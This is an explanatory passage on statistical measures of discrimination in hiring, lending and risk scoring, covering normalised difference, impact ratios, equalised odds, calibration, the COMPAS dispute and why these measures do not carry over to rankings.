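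### Normalising the difference

The mean difference depends on how many people an institution selects. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (Žliobaitė, 2015) points out that the difference shrinks to zero as the institution moves towards accepting everyone or nobody, even if the underlying scores stay the same. The paper corrects for this by dividing the mean difference by the largest gap possible at the same selection rate.

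That gap occurs when the whole comparison group has priority. Žliobaitė compares this to a possibly fictional evacuation of the Titanic in which every first-class passenger gets a place in a lifeboat before any third-class passenger. If c is the comparison group's share of the pool, then:

largest possible gap = the smaller of r ÷ c and (1 − r) ÷ (1 − c)

The first expression applies when there are no more places than members of the comparison group. All the places go to that group, so its selection rate is r ÷ c and the protected group's is zero. The second applies when there are more places than that, so everyone in the comparison group gets one and the gap equals the share of the protected group left without a place.

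If the employer hires the top five of the twenty applicants, r is 5/20 and c is 12/20. The largest gap that any choice of five people could produce is 0.25 ÷ 0.6, or 0.42. The actual gap is 5/12, which equals this maximum, so the normalised difference is 1.

The formula needs an adjustment when the gap favours the protected group. If the employer hires only one person, who belongs to the protected group, the mean difference is 0 − 1/8, or −0.125. Dividing this by 0.083 gives −1.5, which is below the survey's stated lower limit of −1. Swapping the groups in the denominator changes the denominator to 0.125 and the result to −1.

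Žliobaitė tested the measure on American census records, with high income as the favourable outcome and sex as the protected characteristic. The mean difference in the data was 19.9 percentage points and the normalised difference was 0.54. A standard statistical model, trained without information on sex, produced a smaller mean difference of 17.6 points. But the model also predicted a high income for fewer people, 20.1% instead of 24.7%, which reduced the largest possible gap, so the normalised difference rose to 0.60. The model had therefore increased discrimination relative to the possible maximum, even though the mean difference fell slightly.

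When Žliobaitė varied the threshold for predicting a high income, the normalised difference stayed roughly constant over much of the range. On the twenty-applicant list, however, it falls from 1 for five hires to 0.375 for eight and 0 for ten. Normalising adjusts for the effect of the number of places on the largest possible gap, but not for differences in how the groups are ordered in different parts of a ranking.

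### The simulation

Žliobaitė's survey compared the measures on artificial data with a known amount of discrimination. Each run began with 10,000 records with random scores and randomly assigned groups, so there was no discrimination at first. To add 30% discrimination, for example, the program picked 30% of the records at random, sorted them by score and reassigned their group labels so that the comparison group had the highest scores and the protected group the lowest. The program then accepted the highest scorers from all the records, up to a chosen acceptance rate. Žliobaitė varied the acceptance rate, the size of the protected group and the amount of discrimination, and averaged the results over 100 runs for each setting.

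The normalised difference always matched the level of discrimination planted in the data, but the mean difference and mutual information could be far too low when the groups or outcomes were unbalanced. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 9,000 of them from the protected group, and 9,000 are accepted, with the comparison group taking complete priority. All 1,000 people in that group get in, and so do 8,000 of the 9,000 others, or 89%. The mean difference is only 0.11. The impact ratio is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule even though no larger gap is possible at that acceptance rate.

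Ratios could also exaggerate discrimination. If the protected group again makes up 90% of the pool but only 10% of people are accepted, planting 10% discrimination produces acceptance rates of about 9% for the protected group and 19% for everyone else. The impact ratio is then 0.47, more than halfway from no discrimination to the maximum. Žliobaitė also objects that the scale is uneven, because discrimination against the protected group gives ratios between 1 and 0, while discrimination in its favour gives ratios above 1 with no fixed limit. Equal distances on the scale therefore do not represent equal amounts of discrimination.

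The survey therefore recommends the normalised difference in general, and the simpler mean difference when the groups and outcomes are roughly balanced. It advises against ratios and mutual information. The mean difference has remained in use, for instance in the FAccT tutorial *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, which covers software for correcting biased classifiers.

The simulation is weaker evidence for the normalised difference than it seems, because it defines discrimination in the way that this measure was built to detect. The gap is about zero in the randomly mixed records and the largest possible in the others. If the others make up 30% of the records, the overall gap is about 30% of the largest possible, so the normalised difference must be about 0.3.

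A ratio would better measure another kind of discrimination. Suppose a manager discards, at random, half of the protected applicants who would otherwise be hired. If the employer hires 6 of the 12 comparison applicants, it hires 2 of the 8 protected ones. If it hires all 12, it hires 4 of the 8. The impact ratio is 0.5 in both cases, which correctly shows that protected applicants are half as likely to be hired as comparison applicants. The normalised difference is 0.375 in the first case and 1 in the second, although the manager behaved the same way in both.

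### When few people are selected

Employment law has nevertheless kept the impact ratio, which has a clear advantage over the mean difference when many applicants compete for few jobs, as often happens in hiring. If an employer hires 20 of 1,000 men and 10 of 1,000 women, the mean difference is 0.01, which looks negligible. The impact ratio is 0.5, because a woman's chance is half a man's. However, the ratio does not show that the gap is only ten people, and the z-test from employment law gives 1.84, just short of significance.

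The normalised difference for this employer is 0.33, so it also picks up the disparity. In fact, when there are no more places than members of the comparison group, it is equal to 1 minus the elift. The largest possible gap is then r ÷ c, and the overall rate r is c × r₂ + (1 − c) × r₁. Substituting these into the formula gives:

normalised difference = (r₂ − r₁) × c ÷ r = (r − r₁) ÷ r = 1 − elift

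So in much of hiring, the survey's preferred measure contains the same information as one of the ratios it advises against. Unlike the impact ratio, elift compares the protected group with the whole pool, which includes the protected group itself, so a large protected group pulls the pool's average towards its own rate. *The index lift in data mining has a close relationship* makes the same point about medical data, where lift depends on how common a risk factor is and a ratio between the two groups does not.

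The normalised difference can depend heavily on the protected group's share of applicants. If an employer hires 2% of the comparison group and 1% of the protected group, the normalised difference is 0.47 when the protected group makes up 10% of applicants and 0.09 when it makes up 90%. The impact ratio is 0.5 in both cases. An auditor who relied on the normalised difference could overlook a serious disadvantage to women in an occupation where most applicants are women.

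Very small numbers distort both measures. If an employer hires one person from the twenty-applicant list and that person belongs to the comparison group, the impact ratio is 0 and the normalised difference is 1, their most extreme values, while the mean difference is only 0.08. Drawing one name by lot would produce this result 60% of the time. With five hires, a random draw would leave out the protected group about 5% of the time, so even a normalised difference of 1 is only moderate evidence that the result was not due to chance.

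### Equal qualifications

All the absolute measures except balanced residuals use only the decision and the person's group. Like the tests from employment law, they therefore treat everyone as equally qualified, which Žliobaitė says is rarely true. As a result, they can overstate or understate discrimination. If a protected group is better qualified on average, equal selection rates may hide discrimination against it.

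Shingaki and Kuroki (2024), in *New Proportion Measures of Discrimination Based on Natural Direct and Indirect Effects*, add that a gap of zero can result from two effects that cancel out. For example, an employer might mark women down for being women but reward a qualification that more women than men hold. Shingaki and Kuroki also argue that most measures do not express discrimination as a proportion between 0 and 1, so the same value may mean different things in different populations.

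In the twenty-applicant list, the normalised difference for the top five is 1 whether those five were the only applicants with a licence the job requires or the only ones without it. Žliobaitė's solution is to divide people into segments with similar qualifications and apply an absolute measure within each. The survey offers no general method for choosing the segments, and whoever chooses them has to justify them.

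## Measures that allow for qualifications or true outcomes, 2009 to 2017

Conditional measures compare groups only among people who are alike in some relevant respect. They may share a recorded qualification, such as a degree, or a true outcome known only later, such as repaying a loan.

### People with the same qualifications

The traditional method is regression, in which an analyst fits an equation that predicts the decision from each person's group and other characteristics, called controls. The coefficient for the group estimates the gap between members of the two groups who have the same values on every control. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives a test statistic, which in large samples can be compared with the same thresholds as z.

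Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used regression to study COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Among Florida defendants who had no new arrest within two years, a black defendant's odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times a white defendant's. Controlling for age, sex, number of previous offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72.

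Such an equation assumes a particular relationship between each control and the outcome. In Chouldechova's, every additional previous offence multiplies the odds of a high-risk rating by about 1.33, whether it is the first or the twentieth. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes another weakness. Detailed records often let an analyst reconstruct the protected characteristic from the others. If an employer rejects women because they are women, and the controls include enough characteristics that differ between the sexes, an analyst using the equation can attribute the rejections to those characteristics and find no effect of sex.

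Correcting a model until its mean difference is zero also removes any legitimate part of the gap. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, proposed allowing for the part that characteristics such as education explain. The same three researchers' unexplained difference subtracts this explained part from the mean difference. An analyst sorts people into strata, such as levels of education, and calculates:

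explained difference = sum over strata of (reference rate × (comparison group's share in the stratum − protected group's share in the stratum))

unexplained difference = mean difference − explained difference

A group's share in a stratum is the proportion of the group's members who belong to that stratum. The reference rate is the selection rate that the stratum ought to have. The researchers recommend using the simple average of the two groups' actual selection rates in that stratum.

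Suppose a university has two courses. One accepts 80% of applicants of either sex and the other accepts 20%.

| Course | Men applying | Men accepted | Women applying | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to enter | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Harder to enter | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 100 | 32 |

The mean difference is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. The explained difference is 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8), which is also 0.36, so the unexplained difference is 0. The university could reach statistical parity only by giving both courses the same acceptance rate or by treating men and women differently within a course.

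If the easier course accepts only 60% of women, the university accepts 28 women and the mean difference rises to 0.40. The reference rate for that course falls to 0.7, which makes the explained difference 0.30 and the unexplained difference 0.10. Using the course's overall acceptance rate, 76%, as the reference would reduce the unexplained difference to 0.064. Most applicants to that course are men, so the overall rate is close to the men's rate and more of the gap counts as explained.

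With the recommended reference rate, the unexplained difference is an average of the gaps within the strata, weighted by the average of the two groups' shares. Gaps in opposite directions can therefore cancel out. If one course favoured men by 20 percentage points and the other favoured women by 20, the total in this example would be 0, although both courses discriminated. An analyst should look at each stratum as well as the total.

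The result also depends on facts about the applicants that the decisions do not record. In the twenty-applicant list, interviewing the first eight people gives a mean difference of 0.25. If those eight are the only applicants with a licence that the job requires, the licence explains the whole gap. If the first ten have the licence, it explains none of the gap, because half of each group is licensed. The employer then interviews all six licensed comparison applicants but only two of the four licensed protected applicants.

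Strata become impractical with many controls, because few people share the same values on all of them. Žliobaitė describes a solution that borrows the propensity score from medical statistics. An analyst trains a model to predict from the other characteristics how likely each person is to belong to the protected group, then divides people into five ranges of this probability and measures the gap within each range. This reduces any number of controls to one, but it implicitly accepts every characteristic in the model as a legitimate explanation. It also fails when the characteristics predict group membership too well, because most ranges then contain hardly anyone from one of the groups.

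Another measure, belift, excludes characteristics that correlate with the protected one as explanations. It divides the selection rate of protected applicants with given characteristics by the rate for all applicants who match them on the characteristics that do not correlate with group membership. Course choice correlates with sex, so belift compares women who apply to the harder course with all applicants. Their acceptance rates are 20% and 50%, which gives a belift of 0.4 and suggests severe discrimination. The unexplained difference for the same admissions is 0 because course choice counts as an explanation in that measure.

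### Controls that carry discrimination

A control may itself result from discrimination. *Testing discrimination in practice* gives the example of a company whose pay gap between men and women disappears after an analyst controls for performance reviews. If managers give women worse reviews for the same work, controlling for the reviews hides part of the discrimination. Similarly, the university might offer fewer places on a course because mostly women apply for it, and the unexplained difference would still be 0.

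The same difficulty affects experiments. The textbook chapter describes a study in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships. The researchers chose testers of similar age and education and gave them scripts and similar clothes. Black men still received final offers about $1,100 higher than those white men received. If dealers also discriminate based on speech or dress that they associate with race, this design excludes part of the effect, so the result is arguably a lower limit on the discrimination black customers face.

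Leaving out a relevant control can also be just as misleading. A study of parole hearings found that the rate of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero before each of the judges' food breaks, then recovered. The researchers checked for other explanations, found none, and attributed the fall to mental fatigue. A later investigation found that prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed much less often, came last in each session. An analyst who refuses all controls because they might reflect discrimination will make the same kind of mistake.

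The best reply to the objection is therefore to justify each control separately. An analyst has to ask why the groups differ on it and whether the decision-maker should be held responsible for that difference. For example, if women negotiate less hard for pay rises, no statistical test can settle whether an employer has a duty to compensate for this.

Causal measures, including Shingaki and Kuroki's, make these choices explicit. An analyst draws a diagram of what affects what, then separates the direct effect of the protected characteristic from effects that pass through factors such as course choice, and from associations due to common causes. The results are only as reliable as the diagram, and an analyst usually cannot tell from records of decisions alone which diagram is right.

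### Comparing individuals

Structural measures estimate how many people suffer discrimination, by comparing each person with similar people. Situation testing, which Luong, Ruggieri and Turini proposed in 2011, starts with the protected applicants whom the decision-maker rejected. For each of them, a program finds a fixed number of the most similar people in each group and calculates:

difference = selection rate of the most similar comparison applicants − selection rate of the most similar protected applicants

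If an employer accepted four of the five men most similar to a rejected woman, but only one of the five most similar women, the difference in acceptance rates is 0.6. The analyst sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and reports the proportion of rejected protected applicants whose difference reaches it.

Consistency, from a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues, compares each person with the most similar people from either group:

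consistency = 1 − average difference between a person's decision and the decisions for the most similar people

Decisions count as 1 or 0, so consistency equals 1 if everyone gets the same decision as all the people most similar to them. The formula does not use group membership, which can lead to absurd results. Žliobaitė describes a bank that considers only where applicants live. All the white applicants live in one neighbourhood and get loans, while all the non-white applicants live in another and are refused. Everyone gets the same decision as their nearest neighbours, so consistency is perfect, even though the mean difference is 1, which means complete discrimination.

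Situation testing would detect this case, because it compares each rejected applicant with white applicants even if the nearest ones live in the other neighbourhood. But those white applicants differ from the rejected applicant in the only respect that the bank considered. The analyst has to decide that neighbourhood is not a legitimate reason for refusing a loan, just as when choosing the controls in a regression.

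Both measures also need a definition of similarity. Someone must decide, for instance, whether two years of experience make up for a lower grade. In 2012, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues turned the idea of treating similar people similarly into a formal definition of fairness. Hardt, Price and Srebro objected in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that a suitable measure of similarity can be hard to find, and proposed using true outcomes instead.

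### People with the same true outcome

Hardt and colleagues had two objections to statistical parity. A lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Statistical parity can also rule out perfect decisions. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other would repay, a lender who approved exactly those people would violate it.

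Their alternatives use two rates:

true positive rate = people correctly selected ÷ everyone who truly qualifies

false positive rate = people wrongly selected ÷ everyone who does not truly qualify

Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate to be the same in both groups. A person who would repay a loan then has the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. Equalised odds requires the false positive rate to be the same as well. Perfect decisions satisfy both conditions, because they give both groups a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.

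To apply either condition to the twenty-applicant list, an analyst has to know who would do the job well. Suppose the applicants in positions 1 to 4, 7 to 10, 15 and 16 would, which is half of each group. If the employer interviews the first eight, the true positive rate is 4/6 for the comparison group and 2/4 for the protected group, so equal opportunity is violated, to the protected group's disadvantage. If the employer interviews the first ten, the selection rates are equal, but equal opportunity is violated in the protected group's favour, because the true positive rate is 4/6 for the comparison group and 4/4 for the protected group.

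Hardt and colleagues also showed how to make an existing classifier satisfy equalised odds without retraining it. In each group, a program keeps some proportion of the classifier's acceptances and turns some proportion of its rejections into acceptances, choosing the people at random. An optimisation finds the proportions that equalise both rates with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for men, but 0.8 and 0.2 for women. The program can equalize these rates by rejecting 12.5% of the men whom the classifier accepted and accepting 12.5% of those it rejected. This makes decisions about men worse and does not directly help women. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in shifting the burden of inaccurate predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can recover the loss by improving the predictions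 for women.

If the classifier produces a score, the program can instead use a different cut-off for each group, which achieves equal opportunity without random choices. Either method requires knowing the person's group at the time of the decision. Žliobaitė argues that a model should not use group membership at that point, even for this purpose, because two people who differed only in their sex could get different decisions, which would be direct discrimination. On that view, a developer may use group membership while training the model but not afterwards.

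A score can also satisfy equalised odds. It does so if, among people with the same true outcome, the scores have the same distribution in both groups. Any single cut-off then satisfies equalised odds too, so an analyst doesn't need to know which cut-off the decision-maker will use.

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of every measure that uses only groups, predictions and outcomes. Two processes can produce identical data on all three, even though most people would consider one fair and the other unfair. To tell them apart, an analyst must know what information the predictions use and how it relates to the protected characteristic.

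### People with the same score

Calibration compares people with the same predicted probability. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, about 70% of the people who score 0.7 turn out to have the predicted property, and likewise for every other score. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration is a property of the score itself and does not depend on later decisions.

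Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why calibration matters. If 70% of the men with a certain score will succeed but only 50% of the women with that score will, an employer has a reason to treat men and women with the same score differently. Calibration removes that reason by requiring that men and women with the same score succeed at the same rate.

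Predictive parity is the corresponding condition for yes/no decisions. It requires both groups to have the same precision, which is the share of people selected who truly qualify. An employer can test it using only records of the people it hired, but a failure is easy to misinterpret. Suppose an employer hires everyone with a calibrated score of at least 0.6. Of the 100 men hired, 50 scored 0.6 and 50 scored 0.9, so about 75 will do well. Of the 100 women hired, 90 scored 0.6 and 10 scored 0.9, so about 63 will. An analyst who saw only these success rates might conclude that the employer held men to a higher standard, although it used the same cut-off for everyone.

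### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, these measures gave conflicting results for COMPAS. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted scores of 5 to 10 as higher risk. A "positive" here is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant.

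| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low risk, or 1 minus the true positive rate. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk score, and ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied in *Response to ProPublica* that it "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion. The company argued that precision was similar for both groups, and other researchers found that the scores were well calibrated.

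*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had assembled its two-year data in a way that included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected precision but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding about unequal errors still held after the correction.

Counting only people with scores of 8 or more as high risk, as some critics proposed, would not have settled the dispute either. Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at that cut-off too. The differences persisted among defendants with few or no previous offences.

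### Why the conditions conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute were measuring quantities that constrain each other:

false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true positive rate

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people have the property. If precision and the true positive rate are both 0.8, the program correctly selects 400 of them. Those 400 make up 80% of everyone selected, so the program also wrongly selects 100 of the 500 people who lack the property, which is a false positive rate of 0.2.

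In a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.25, the program correctly selects 200 of 250 people and wrongly selects 50 of 750. The false positive rate is 0.067, a third of the first group's, although precision and the true positive rate are the same. The selection rates also differ, because the program selects 500 people from the first group and 250 from the second, an impact ratio of 0.5.

Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, equal precision is incompatible with equal false positive and false negative rates. A few extreme exceptions follow from the equation. If precision is 1 in both groups, both false positive rates are zero, and the false negative rates can also be equal. A program that selects nobody also has equal error rates, but its precision is undefined. A program whose selections are all wrong could also satisfy all the conditions.

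The equation also implies that if precision and the true positive rate had been the same for black defendants as for white defendants, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been 38%, rather than the 45% that ProPublica observed. The rate for white defendants was 23%, so the difference in recorded base rates alone accounts for about two thirds of the COMPAS gap. The errors can still cause harm. In Chouldechova's example of a court that jails everyone rated high risk and nobody else, a black defendant who would not reoffend is almost twice as likely to go to jail as a white one.

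Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They considered calibration within groups and two balance conditions. One balance condition requires people who have the predicted property to receive the same average score in both groups, and the other requires the same for people who lack it. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

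The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of members who have the property and x the average score of those who lack it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate:

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

Rearranging gives x = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the groups have different base rates p, this is possible only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. For example, if the base rates are 0.5 and 0.25 and y = 0.7 in both groups, x must be 0.3 in the first group and 0.1 in the second.

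When the base rates are equal, giving everyone a score equal to the base rate satisfies all three conditions, though such a score is useless for choosing between people. More informative scores may or may not satisfy them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. The result applies to human judgments as well as to software, because the proof does not depend on how the scores are produced.

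Statistical parity, which here requires the groups' average scores to be equal, also conflicts with the other conditions if base rates differ. A calibrated score must then have a different average in each group. So must a score that meets the two balance conditions, unless its average is the same for people who have the property and people who lack it.

### Choosing between them

Someone therefore has to decide which condition matters most. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. Chouldechova suggests it may sometimes be best to let precision differ. Matching both false positive rates and precision in the COMPAS data would mean rating about 70% of black reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% under the actual scores.

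In hiring, the choice of measure depends partly on whose interests count. An employer wants to know what proportion of the people it selects will do well, which is precision. A well-qualified applicant cares more about the chance of being selected, which is the true positive rate. Equal opportunity is easier to defend here than equalised odds, because unqualified applicants have a weaker claim to an equal chance of being offered a job by mistake.

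Some evaluators report several measures instead of choosing one. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) used hiring data to test eight tools that build predictive models automatically. The tests measured statistical parity, error rates and precision, because no single result could represent them all. Very few of the tools displayed group measures such as equalised odds, so an employer without a data scientist could easily build a hiring model without seeing that the measures conflict.

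### Missing and biased outcomes

All the error-rate measures require true outcomes, and employers observe these only for people they hire. Nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have done well, so nobody can calculate the true positive rate directly. *Testing discrimination in practice* calls this the selective labels problem. An employer could solve it by hiring a random sample of applicants regardless of their scores, but such experiments are expensive, raise ethical concerns and rarely happen.

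The recorded outcome may also differ from the true one. Researchers studying COMPAS measured arrests, but many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites federal figures showing that the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the gap between the groups' recorded base rates will be larger or smaller than the true gap, and so will the gap between their error rates.

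Like balanced residuals, the error-rate measures can make a discriminatory model appear perfect when the recorded outcomes are biased. Suppose that 50 of 100 employees in each group do their jobs well, but managers give good ratings to all 50 in the comparison group and only 40 in the protected group. A model that exactly reproduces the ratings satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity but rejects ten good workers from the protected group, and more data with the same bias would not correct this.

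The measures in this section need the following data in addition to the decisions:

| Measure | Additional data needed |
|---|---|
| Regression, propensity strata, unexplained difference | group membership and legitimate qualifications for everyone in the pool |
| Situation testing | group membership, qualifications and a definition of similarity |
| Consistency | qualifications and a definition of similarity |
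| Equal opportunity | group membership and the identity of everyone who truly qualifies, including people rejected |
| Equalised odds | group membership and true outcomes for everyone in the pool |
| Predictive parity | group membership and true outcomes for the people selected |
| Calibration within groups | group membership, predicted probabilities and true outcomes at each score |

Of all these data, the twenty-applicant list supplies only group membership.

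## Why most measures do not carry over to a ranking, 2016

Even the simplest of these measures requires a pool of people, each person's group and a decision about them. The twenty-applicant list has no decisions, so most of the formulas do not work on it. Yang and Stoyanovich observed in 2016 that the places in a ranking are better or worse than one another but "not strictly positive or negative", so a ranking alone does not provide decisions.

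### The missing cut-off

To calculate a selection rate, an analyst has to treat everyone down to position k as selected and everyone below it as rejected. On the twenty-applicant list, the choice of k determines the result.

| Cut-off (k) | Protected applicants selected | Comparison applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 12 | 1 |
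| 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 12 | 2 |
| 20 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 | 1 |

The applicants and their order are the same in every row. The four-fifths rule divides the lower selection rate by the higher one. Under this rule, there is adverse impact on the protected group at cut-offs from 1 to 9, on the comparison group at cut-offs from 12 to 17, and on neither group at the other five cut-offs.

Significance tests don't solve this problem. In a random ordering of the twenty names, the first six would all come from the comparison group about 2.4% of the time, and the first fourteen would include all eight protected applicants just as often. An analyst could therefore find a statistically significant disadvantage to the protected group at k = 6 and a significant advantage at k = 14.

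The direction of a disparity can change within a real ranking too. In *hyperFA\*IR*, Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) studied students at an elite university, ranked by grades. In one cohort, women were over-represented throughout the ranking except at the very top.

This is a particular problem when the person who chooses k has an interest in the result. A software vendor could report the ratio at k = 10, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could report it at k = 8. Choosing k before seeing the list would prevent this, but someone would have to know how far people will read, and recruiters who use the same platform stop at different points. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* adds that thresholds may change over time, and that there may be no formal decision process if people only consult the output. Even a single employer may not know k in advance.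 If it offers jobs to the first eight applicants and two decline, it may go on to the applicants in positions 9 and 10, who are both protected. The impact ratio for offers then rises from 0.5 to 1.

Averaging over readers does not necessarily help. If half of recruiters stop after five names and the other half after fourteen, a protected applicant has a 50% chance of being above the cut-off and comparison applicants have an average chance of 46%, a ratio of 1.09. The ratio is close to 1 even though half of the recruiters see no protected applicants and the other half see all of them.

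### Unequal places above the cut-off

The impact ratio also ignores the order on each side of the cut-off. If the employer selects the first eight people for interview, the ratio is 0.5 whether the two protected applicants come seventh and eighth or first and second. The order matters if the employer fills the job after the fourth interview.

In the university example, replacing e with f makes the selection rates equal, but the order, b, c, d, f, still puts both men ahead of both women. Because the university interviews people in ranked order, Zehlike and colleagues also consider a stricter requirement, that men and women be represented proportionally in every prefix of the ranking. Swapping c and d puts a man and a woman in the first two places. This is as close as possible to meeting the requirement, because the first place alone can never be proportional.

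*Reranking individuals* (2024) makes the same point about research on fair classifiers. Equal outcomes between groups do not imply a fair ranking. Fair ranking is a stricter requirement because a measure must hold for different prefixes of the ranking. Yang and Stoyanovich concluded that parity matters more near the top, so they gave earlier cut-offs more weight in rND and two related measures.

A recent test of hiring software suggests that a measure based on a single cut-off can miss changes in ranking. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) used invented CVs that differed only in details such as sex, age or disability. The proportion of applicants who stayed above the cut-off was within the tolerance for every variation, but a measure of how far applicants moved in the ranking gave borderline results. This is weak evidence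 of bias, because one of the borderline results was for the neutral version of the CVs. It does show that the choice of measure can determine whether an auditor investigates further.

### One person's rise is another's fall

A bank can approve every borrower who is likely to repay, but only one person can be first in a ranking. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the first of five reasons why measures for classifiers fail when applied to search engines and recommendation software. Some of this software also places varied results near the top, so a news article that covers the same story as the first result may lose second place to a less useful article.

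The formula from *Castaneda* does not account for this dependence, because it treats each selection as an independent draw with a constant probability. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues show how the probability changes when ten people, three of them from the protected group, apply to attend a conference. The first random draw has a 30% chance of picking a protected applicant. If the first two draws pick one person from each group, two of the remaining eight are protected and the chance falls to 25%. If one person from each group is left for the ninth draw, the chance is 50%.

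When an employer selects k people from a pool of n, and s is the protected group's share of the pool, the correct standard deviation is:

standard deviation = √(k × s × (1 − s)) × √((n − k) ÷ (n − 1))

The second square root is the correction. Among the first six of the twenty applicants, the expected number of protected applicants is 2.4 and the actual number is zero. The uncorrected standard deviation is 1.2, so the shortfall is 2.0 standard deviations. With the correction, the standard deviation is 1.03 and the shortfall is 2.3 standard deviations. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues note that the two methods begin to diverge once the selection exceeds about 10% of the pool. The z-test for two proportions already allows for nearly all of this effect, and its denominator needs a correction of only 2.6% for twenty people.

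The dependence between outcomes is easy to handle at a single cut-off. It is harder to handle when an analyst tests several cut-offs, because everyone in the top five is also in the top ten, so the results are not independent. The dependence also complicates attempts to correct a ranking. Hardt and colleagues' method for equalised odds randomly turns some rejections into acceptances, but if the number of places is fixed, every extra acceptance displaces someone else.

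### Few people at the top

There is little data at the top of a ranking, where the places matter most. The protected group's share of first place can only be 0% or 100%. A random draw of five from the twenty applicants would include no one from the protected group slightly more than 5% of the time, so no ordering could show a significant disadvantage at the 5% level within the first five places.

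The smaller a group's expected share of a ranking, the more positions a test needs to detect the group's absence. In *FA\*IR*, Zehlike and colleagues calculated how many protected people a ranking must contain to pass a test at the 10% significance level. If the group should make up at least 10% of the ranking, a list with none of its members in the first twelve places still passes. By the same calculation, a list with no members of the group would first fail at position 22, which many readers never reach.

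An analyst can extend the prefix, but this adds people whom readers of the ranking may ignore. A job platform can instead combine thousands of searches, though an employer with one vacancy has only one list. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that systems like job platforms rank the same items repeatedly and often personalise the results, so someone who comes low in one list may come high in the next.

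### Missing outcomes and missing applicants

Several measures compare people by relevance, meaning how well a person or item fits what the ranking is for. Employers seldom learn this about people near the bottom of a list. Suppose an employer hires the first eight of the twenty applicants, and everyone does well except the people from positions 5 and 6. Four employees from the comparison group and two from the protected group have proved suitable, but nobody knows whether the six remaining applicants in each group would have. If none of them would have done well, the true positive rate is 1 for both groups. If all of them would have, it is 4/10 for the comparison group and 2/8 for the protected group. Any combination in between is possible, so the employer cannot tell whether equal opportunity holds.

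Analysts can use predicted relevance instead. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) calculated fairness measures for the same rankings with true and with predicted relevance. The results differed significantly in paired comparisons but not in unpaired ones, and the differences were often small. This is mildly reassuring, but employers cannot check the size of the error because they lack the true values.

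Relevance may not have a single true value, because it can depend on who is searching. Whether a borrower repays a loan, by contrast, does not depend on which bank employee assessed the application. In an example from Ekstrand and colleagues, a programmer and a herpetologist who both search for "python" probably want different results. Two managers hiring for the same job title may likewise want different people.

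The list may also omit part of the pool. Suppose twelve more protected people had applied for the job and a keyword filter had rejected them all. If the employer interviews the first ten people on the list, the impact ratio within the list is 1. Among all 32 applicants, the selection rates are 4/20 for the protected group and 6/12 for the comparison group, so the ratio is 0.4. This problem affects yes/no decisions too, but it is easier to overlook in a ranking because the software may show only the people it retrieved. Measures designed for rankings also differ in whether they use the full pool or only the people retrieved.

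### Statistics that use the whole order

Rank-based statistics avoid several of these obstacles. The Mann–Whitney test, which Žliobaitė's survey mentions briefly, adds up the positions of one group's members and compares the total with the one expected if the order were random:

expected total = n₁ × (n + 1) ÷ 2

Here n₁ is the number of people in the protected group and n is the number in the pool. For the twenty-applicant list, the expected total is 8 × 21 ÷ 2 = 84. The protected applicants hold positions 7 to 14, which also add up to 84, so the average position is 10.5 in both groups and the test finds no difference between them.

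The test requires no cut-off, scores or outcomes. It also accounts for the dependence between positions, because it compares the list with random orderings of the same people. The area under the curve (AUC) expresses the same comparison in terms of pairs of people.

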